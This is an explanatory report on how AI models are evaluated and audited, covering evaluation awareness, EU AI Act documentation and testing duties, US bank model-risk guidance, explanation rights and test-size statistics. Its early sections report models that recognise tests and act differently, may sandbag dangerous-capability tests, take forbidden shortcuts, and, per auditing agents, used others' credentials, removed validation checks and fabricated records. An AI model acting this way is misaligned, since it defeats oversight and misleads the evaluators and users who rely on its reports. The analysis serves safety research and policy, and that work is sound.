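The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model's written reasoning mentions being in a test. Another model usually does the counting, so the result depends on the instructions that model is given. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate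 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. The two sets of figures aren't comparable because the models and tests differed.

Such counts are a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Researchers can instead show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. The first systematic study to do this, in 2025, used 1,000 transcripts. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. Human reviewers were almost perfect on the agent transcripts, at 0.996. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests.

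Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, updated the method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They put up to five questions to the model about each transcript, such as whether the user seems to have a genuine need, and calculated

P(eval) = (1/K) · Σ v_k

where K is the number of questions and v_k is 1 if the answer to question k points to a test and 0 if it points to real use. A transcript that four answers out of five mark as a test scores 0.8. The AUC of these scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

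These scores depend on details of the method. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, which lowered some AUCs by up to 0.08. Every model also judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the choice of transcripts can change the ranking. A model might also answer dishonestly, which the researchers did not test. They regard their figures as an upper limit because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

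Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal values. In its audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the company's system card that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes findings by Neo Research that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also recognise tests.

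### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. A high rate of recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a test result, but it doesn't show whether the result is too good or too bad. cheema's main criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction.

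OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test checks whether an agent heeds warnings it encounters during a long task. The comparison used anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models behaved worse in tests than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, the opposite of what most people would expect. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and, wrongly, in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

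The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. Runs in which the model correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate was only 22.8% when the model inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it took the warning itself for a trick. To check whether these inferences caused the difference, Hsu and Arnesen added information to the prompt. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially raised success rates and naming the wrong one substantially lowered them. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between tests and real cases is only approximate and that six models are a small sample.

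*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which a model did behave better when told that its task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

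This result may well be compatible with OpenAI's finding that merely mentioning a test changes little, despite the apparent conflict. The added line did more than mention a test, since it also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective.

Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models on a set of tasks designed to tempt it, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. A buyer who saw only the results of the purpose-built tests would have thought the model was more honest than it was.

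A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or to avoid closer monitoring. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers this possibility, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A regulator thus can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the size and direction of the error depend on the model and on what it takes the test to be measuring.

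### More realistic tests

Models can recognise a test from inconsistent answers by simulated tools, synthetic data and obstacles that look deliberately placed. Developers can remove many of these cues, but the improvement may not last. According to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Developers would have to keep rebuilding their tests, and a score from last year's version might not be comparable with this year's.

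Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on transcripts of real internal work and runs them on realistic infrastructure. But Business Standard reports that the company considers its measures of evaluation awareness imperfect and accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If so, a drop in measured awareness could mean either that the test has become more realistic or that the model still recognises it but no longer shows this.

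### Tests built from real usage

Developers can also build tests from past failures. After a series of incidents with a new model, OpenAI paused internal use of it and turned the observed failures into tests. The company found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is better evidence than a high score alone because it includes a check of the model's behaviour in use. However, OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and such tests mainly cover failures similar to those already seen.

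Another way to test a model is to take a real conversation, delete the last part and have the new model continue from there. The model sees a real user's request, but if it calls a tool, software has to simulate the answer, and an inconsistency can reveal that it is a test. The rest of the conversation also reflects the model that originally wrote it. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the original model still affected how much the conversation looked like a test.

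OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with auditing agents given a large computing budget to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI assessing how well the company's tests capture such behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

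### Suppressing the signal inside the model

If researchers can find the internal pattern that corresponds to "this is a test", they can suppress it and run the test again. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one pattern that distinguishes tests from conversations moderately increased misaligned behaviour, and the model mentioned tests less often. Suppressing other patterns, including random ones chosen for comparison, had much smaller effects.

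When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 did under normal conditions but less than Sonnet 4.5. The model had therefore looked somewhat safer in the ordinary test than it did with the pattern suppressed. It is less certain that the second result is closer to the model's behaviour in use, because suppressing the pattern may have affected the model in other ways, and the researchers may not have found every pattern that signals a test.

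Li and colleagues cite several studies that found such patterns in open models. Outside auditors would again depend on the developer for access to closed commercial models.

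## What must developers document, and can an auditor use it?

A developer can deny outside auditors access to its model's weights, but European law will soon require it to document how it built and tested a high-risk system. Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system and releases it under its own name, must draw up a technical file before release and keep it up to date. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to authorities on request.

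### A technical file for the lender's network

Annex IV of the Act lists what the file must contain. The lender's 300-input credit network would need such a file, and its main entries might look like this.

| Required entry | What the lender might write | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| General logic | A neural network turns 300 inputs into a probability of repayment. The lender approves applicants who score above 0.80. | Which inputs the network receives, but not how it combines them |
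| Design choices and assumptions | Every applicant has a domestic payment history. | That the network is unsuitable for newcomers, if the lender noticed it was making this assumption |
| What the system optimises for | The lowest prediction error on past loans | That the network learned only from people who had received a loan |
| Data | Where the loan records came from, and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned them | Missing groups and one-sided sources |
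| Test reports, dated and signed | AUC on held-out loans, with separate results by sex and age | Average accuracy and gaps between the tested groups, but nothing about groups missing from the test |
| Capabilities and limits | Accuracy is lower for loans above €50,000. | Only weaknesses that the lender knows about or could foresee |

A file like this is fairly good at exposing problems in the data and the aim. The lender has repayment records only for people it lent to. If its staff used to turn down most self-employed applicants, the network's training data included few of them, and those few were probably unusually safe. An auditor can spot this problem from two lines of the file without looking inside the network. The pneumonia records had a similar flaw, because they showed how patients fared after treatment.

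The misread zeros are harder to find. The training data had no missing payment histories, so the entry on data cleaning would not mention any. The only clue would be the input's specification, "months since last missed payment, 0 to 60". This would look complete and correct to an auditor unless they knew that the lender planned to serve people from abroad, in which case they might ask what its database stores for someone with no history.

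The file would contain even less about underspecification. Annex IV has no entry for how much a system's behaviour varies between training runs, so a lender that trained 20 networks and kept one could leave the other 19 out of the file. D'Amour and colleagues' 100 versions of BERT differed widely in how strongly they stereotyped professions, but technical files for any two of them would have been almost identical.

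### Instructions for a buyer

Article 13 requires the provider to write instructions for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the inputs it needs, known circumstances that could create risks, and how to collect and interpret its logs. Where appropriate, they must also state how the system performs for particular groups of people.

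The lender is both provider and deployer, so it would be writing the instructions for its own staff. The instructions would matter more if it sold the network to a second bank. The seller knows which borrowers are in the training data and the buyer knows its own customers, and spotting a distribution shift requires both pieces of information. If the instructions described the training data well, a buyer with many customers from abroad could see that the data included nobody like them.

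### Logs and what they leave out

A technical file describes a system before release. Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and significant changes, and monitor how the system works in use.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The provider of a credit model has a good deal of freedom in choosing what to log. A log with only the date, application number and score would let an auditor count refusals but not rerun the decision behind any of them.

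Even a modest log could have exposed the newcomer problem. Suppose the share of applications showing a missed payment in the current month rose from 3% to 15% after the lender opened its service to newcomers. An auditor could see that this was suspicious without understanding the network, then compare a few of the logged zeros with the applicants' own statements.

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Banks must keep them with the records financial law already requires. Someone who learns a year later that other newcomers were refused too may find that the logs have been deleted. But storing logs longer means keeping more personal data about people who never became customers.

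### Documents for general-purpose models

If the lender built its system on another company's language model, that company would have separate duties under Article 53. It would have to prepare the technical documentation described in Annex XI. The required contents include the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the company trained it, the reasons for its main design choices, what the model optimises for, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy training took. Developers of the most advanced models must also include their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

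The developer has to show this file only to the AI Office or a national authority, and only on request. Companies that build on the model get a shorter document about its abilities and limits. Developers of openly licensed models don't have to produce either document unless the model poses systemic risks.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its Transparency chapter contains a standard form that shows which items go only to authorities and which also go to companies that build on the model. Signatories promise to keep old versions of the form for ten years and to answer those companies' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both must show in some other way that their documentation is adequate.

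The lender would learn little about loans from these papers. A developer might truthfully write that it trained the model to predict text and then to give answers that people and automated checks rated highly. The developer probably never tested how the model ranks credit applicants. The lender would still have to write its own Annex IV file for a system whose training data it had never seen.

### What developers publish

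The Annex XI files are confidential, so outsiders can judge only what companies publish voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of the survey, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about training data and computing power.

Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM at the top. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

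Part of the fall may be due to changes in the method. The researchers revised their criteria for the first time that year, adding questions on topics such as data acquisition and monitoring after release. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and adding companies can lower an average even if no other company has changed. The low level in 2025 is therefore more certain than the size of the decline.

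Customers may influence disclosure more than public criticism does. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four developers that sell to businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Business buyers can ask for this information before they sign a contract. But four companies are a small group, and they may have had less to hide.

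Annex XI covers the subjects on which companies publish least, so the AI Office can obtain information that the public can't. The index doesn't measure whether a disclosure is accurate or would help anyone predict the model's behaviour, so a company could score 90 with an unpredictable model.

### Effective challenge in American banks

A document is useful only if a competent person reads it critically. Under the AI Act, no outsider has to read a credit model's technical file before release. American bank supervisors have long emphasized the reader's role more. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces the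 text.

Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", or critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. These reviewers need an incentive to look for faults, the technical skill to find them, and enough authority in the bank for others to act on their findings. The incentive is stronger if they are separate from the developers.

The FDIC's text explains why a bank can't leave this to the staff who use a model. They are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they may think a model is safe because its decisions have turned out well for the bank. The lender's loan officers, for example, would notice borrowers who failed to repay, but wrongly refused newcomers would never appear in the figures as mistakes.

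The 2011 guidance also warned about using a model outside the environment it was designed for, such as for new products or in new markets. A validator with this in mind might well have examined the newcomers' files before the launch. Documentation should let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates, according to *Effective Documentation in Model Risk Management* (Crompton, 2016). The regulators advised banks to reward staff for good documentation, since people who know a model well may not see the point of writing it down.

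The lender's formula could easily meet that standard. An outsider could learn how the lender trained the network but not how the network arrives at a score.

### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring but is less demanding in several respects.

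| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | For the FDIC, those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for an outsider to understand how the model operates | "Adequate", with no stated level of detail |
| Basis for a model's design | Documented theory, generally with support from published research | Theory for some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models for others |
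| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. In an accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

Other kinds of AI remain covered. If the lender were a large bank, its 300-input network would fall within the guidance, but a language model that did the same job would not. The agencies say they excluded generative AI and agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is reasonable, since a standard written for models that produce numerical estimates may fit a chatbot badly. But the exclusion leaves the less predictable system with less guidance, and banks have to work out suitable controls from their general risk policies. In April,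 the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners named after the US government's current term for AI. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, examiners may sort uses of AI into four tiers by seven factors, including explainability, autonomy and whether the bank can reverse a decision. The OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary between runs, or if updates and new prompts change its behaviour. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* highlights, among other considerations, records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions.

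Banks do not have to follow the framework, but it indicates what examiners will ask. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, have a similar list of questions and documents (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Federal regulators have already been asking banks whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

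*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) treats a missing audit trail and an AI agent's rationalisation after the fact as separate failures. If a bank stored only an agent's own summary of its work, that record could be false. A log of every tool call, written by the software around the agent, would show what the agent did, though not why.

### Explaining a refusal

A rejected loan applicant has little use for a technical file and usually no right to see it. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her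 credit too poor.

The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

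With the lender's old formula, this kind of explanation takes a short calculation. An applicant who earns €40,000 and missed a payment 30 months ago has z = −2 + 2 + 1.2 = 1.2. To reach the threshold of 0.80, z has to be at least

ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39

The lender could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if the missed payment had been 35 months ago or their income had been about €43,800.

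The lender can look for such changes without understanding the network, by running the application through it again with different values. Suppose this search shows that the network would have approved a newcomer if their last missed payment had been three years ago. The newcomer, who has never missed a payment, would realise at once that the lender's data were wrong. An explanation of a single decision can therefore expose a fault that the technical file and the accuracy tests did not reveal, because it goes to the person who knows the facts of the case.

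This method also has weaknesses. With a network of 300 inputs, many combinations of changes would usually reverse a refusal, and the lender chooses which to report. The lender could mention income and leave out the applicant's postcode. The reported change may also be unrealistic, such as ten more years in a job for a 22-year-old.

A language model's decisions can vary from run to run, so the lender would have to test each change many times and report how much it shifted the probability of approval.

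If the lender has the language model write the refusal letter instead, the letter may not give the real reasons for the decision, because a model's stated reasons are often unfaithful. The Court's standard concerns the principles *actually* applied, so an unfaithful letter would not be an explanation, however clear it was. The lender could use the letter as a draft and check by experiment whether changing the facts it cites would have changed the result.

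Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the uses in Annex III, and it includes decisions that a person makes with the system's help. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

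A deployer can fulfil much of this without knowing how the model works. A bank employee could truthfully write that a low score from the network and a high existing debt led to the refusal. It is less clear whether the bank must also explain why the score was low. If courts don't require that, people will get an honest account of the procedure but no explanation of the score.

### Records of process and records of behaviour

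All these documents mainly record what people did and believed when they built a system, so a careful company can follow every step and still produce a model that fails in use. Amazon's CV-screening tool, for example, would have been just as biased with excellent documentation.

More rigorous records don't necessarily help. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that a lender publish in advance a diagram of how personal characteristics can influence its decisions, with the forbidden routes marked. For each decision, software would store the inputs, the result and the contribution of each route. A cryptographic signature would make any later alteration detectable.

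The researchers tried this on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants, with direct discrimination against women built into the data. They measured the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender were different and could affect the decision only through the forbidden routes. The share was 0.430, far above the limit of 0.05. When they omitted the direct route from gender to the decision from the diagram, it fell to 0.012, so the same discriminatory model would have passed, with authentic records for every decision.

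A much simpler check, comparing approval rates for men and women, would have given an auditor reason to re-examine the diagram. The model approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women, whatever the diagram contained. A gap in approval rates doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, and the researchers' version without such discrimination also had a gap, though a smaller one (32.1% to 25.5%).

Documentation makes other checks possible. An auditor can replay a disputed decision only if someone logged the inputs and kept the version of the model that made it. Auditors can compare two versions of a model, or two lenders' models, only if there is a record of what was tested on each and how. If a lender has signed a report stating that its network achieves an AUC of 0.85, an auditor can test that claim on new data.

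Records also help to establish who is responsible. A company that gives EU authorities incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under them, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence about its software, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they could be decisive for a patient harmed by diagnostic software but would do little for someone refused a loan.

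The threat of liability can also make documents less candid. A developer that writes down a weakness creates evidence that it knew of the problem, so its lawyers may prefer a list of vague warnings. Annex IV partly counters this by requiring developers to document foreseeable risks as well as known ones, so an omission can count against them too. Authorities that enforce the Act can also demand the training and test data and compare them with what the developer wrote.

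## What testing do laws require, and how much can it prove?

An authority that obtains the lender's test data can check whether the results in the technical file are genuine. Judging whether the lender ran the right tests is harder, because the AI Act mostly lets the lender choose which tests to run.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Providers of high-risk systems must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces that part of the Act. Providers can test at any stage of development but must test before release, and the tests may include trials in real-world conditions.

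The lender might decide, for example, that its network needs an AUC of at least 0.80, with 95% confidence, on loans that weren't used to develop it. The lender has to choose this threshold before testing because otherwise it could pick one just below whatever the network scored.

Repeated attempts can defeat a threshold too. Suppose an inadequate network has only a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the lender trains 20 inadequate networks and tests each on fresh records, the chance that at least one passes is

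1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The testing provisions of Article 9 don't limit the number of attempts. The technical file must contain dated and signed test reports, so an authority could count the failed attempts if the lender filed every report.

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. They must cope with errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, and with attacks such as tampering with the training data.

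Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. The X-ray network that had learned to recognise hospitals would have met a high accuracy threshold at the two hospitals that supplied its training images. Its result on the robustness requirement would have depended on whether the testers included a third hospital.

### Who checks the results

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including credit, recruitment and education, the European Commission's *Article 43* has the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to test the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the legal requirements, and checks that it designed and developed the system as the documentation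 describes.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider of a biometric system that hasn't fully applied the relevant harmonised standards must have the system assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority assesses it instead. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too. Before release, an outsider may therefore examine a network that reads X-rays, while nobody outside the company examines one that refuses loans.

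Annex VII gives notified bodies full access to the training and test data, and lets them run their own tests if the provider's don't satisfy them. As a last resort, they can demand the model itself, including its parameters. The three teams that found a planted objective in a language model had roughly the same access.

The lender's network can face outside scrutiny only after its release. National authorities can then demand its data and, if other checks are insufficient, its source code. They can order the lender to correct or withdraw the system, and breaching the provider's duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

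According to the Act's recitals, the role of outside certifiers is limited in an initial phase because existing certifiers have mostly worked on product safety. That is a fair concern, since a certifier who can't recognise a shortcut adds cost with little benefit. But under self-assessment, the lender's staff who missed the newcomers would be the ones checking the system again.

### Standards without numbers

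Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into technical specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a provider follows a standard the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement unless they can disprove it. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas.

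Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet on standards as of July 2026, lists no main projects on accuracy or robustness except a draft on computer vision. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for its accuracy project, and a second DIN page gives the same date for robustness. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, which covers cybersecurity, has a forecast publication date of January 2027.

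| Subject | State of the standard |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published in July 2026, applicable since 14 October |
| Risk management | Draft of May 2026, out for comment |
| Cybersecurity | Draft out for comment since May 2026 |
| Data quality, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy, robustness | German projects begun in August 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the first standard gained legal effect in October. The standard doesn't specify how accurate a system must be. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that a provider that follows it can rely on the presumption of conformity only for Article 17, which concerns how the company organises its work.

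CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) has a chapter on test plans, real-world trials and test reports, and requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. But it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the lender would decide for itself how many creditworthy people its network may reject.

The lack of a set figure is reasonable, because no single figure could suit both an exam-grading program and a power-grid controller. Sector-specific standards could supply figures later. Until they do, a provider may comply fully with the law while using a threshold that would shock its customers.

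The standards organisations are also in a hurry. They will skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well, and deal with the comments in the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first editions may therefore contain faults that somebody has already pointed out. In late November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how the organisations write these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

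### Tests for general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article does not set a specific test or a passing score.

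A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice agrees to write a framework that defines in advance which risks it will accept, test each model against that framework and send the AI Office a report. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it or hold back the model. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one that has already proved safe.

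The Code requires the company to assign responsibility for this work and distinguishes four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these roles. Dividing the work this way resembles the "effective challenge" of American bank supervisors, because someone other than the person who wants to release a model checks its test results. The Code also requires the company to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

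The AI Office began using its enforcement powers within weeks of receiving them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had apparently confirmed the requests before then in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

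One set of requests covered safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

A request for information mainly yields what the developer already knows. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It is building secure test environments for this and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German outlet Heise. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer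 scientist Alessandro Abate. Its own evaluation could give the Commission the power to insist on more time and access, a power Apollo Research lacked when it tested GPT-6 Astra in three days.

### American laws and the White House accord

American rules for the most capable models mainly require developers to publish information about how they assess risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

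The law doesn't require any specific test. A developer violates the law by making false statements about risk or by not following its own framework, so a developer that sets lenient thresholds and follows them is complying. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further and calls for annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit would catch a developer that ignores its own procedures, but it would be less useful for finding faults in a model that the developer releases and replaces between audits.

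A Californian bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Another, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private bodies certify models with the state's approval, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. This defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

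In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court.

| Rule | Who tests | Outsiders' access | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most Annex III uses | Provider | Authorities can demand data, and source code if necessary | Correction, withdrawal, fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
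| AI Act, biometrics with a notified body | Provider and notified body | Data, and the model as a last resort | No certificate, so no sale |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer, with outside evaluators under the Code | The Commission can demand access to the model | Restriction, recall, fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | No right of access to the model | Up to $1 million per violation |
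| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | No right of access to the model | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Companies, with an outside auditor | No legal right | No legal penalty |

In nearly every row, the company that wants to sell the system also designs the test. That matters less if the test is long and realistic enough that a bad system would almost certainly fail it. A short calculation shows how long such a test has to be.

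### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through n tests without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

A clean result doesn't prove that p is zero, but it makes large values of p implausible. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

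(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests to get the upper limit. The result is slightly too high when there are very few tests. For example, Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The rule gives an upper limit of 23% for its false alarm rate, and the exact formula gives 21%.

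If the tests do produce failures, the bound rises.

| Failures in n tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n |

These figures hold when the number of tests is large and failures are rare. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 tests with no failures, or about 470 with one.

### Cars and chatbots

The best-known use of this calculation concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, asked in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016, how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives

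3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the target would rise to about 435 million miles.

Even a good self-driving fleet could easily fail a test that requires it to drive 275 million miles without causing a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. To have an 80% chance of passing, the fleet would have to be about 13 times safer than human drivers.

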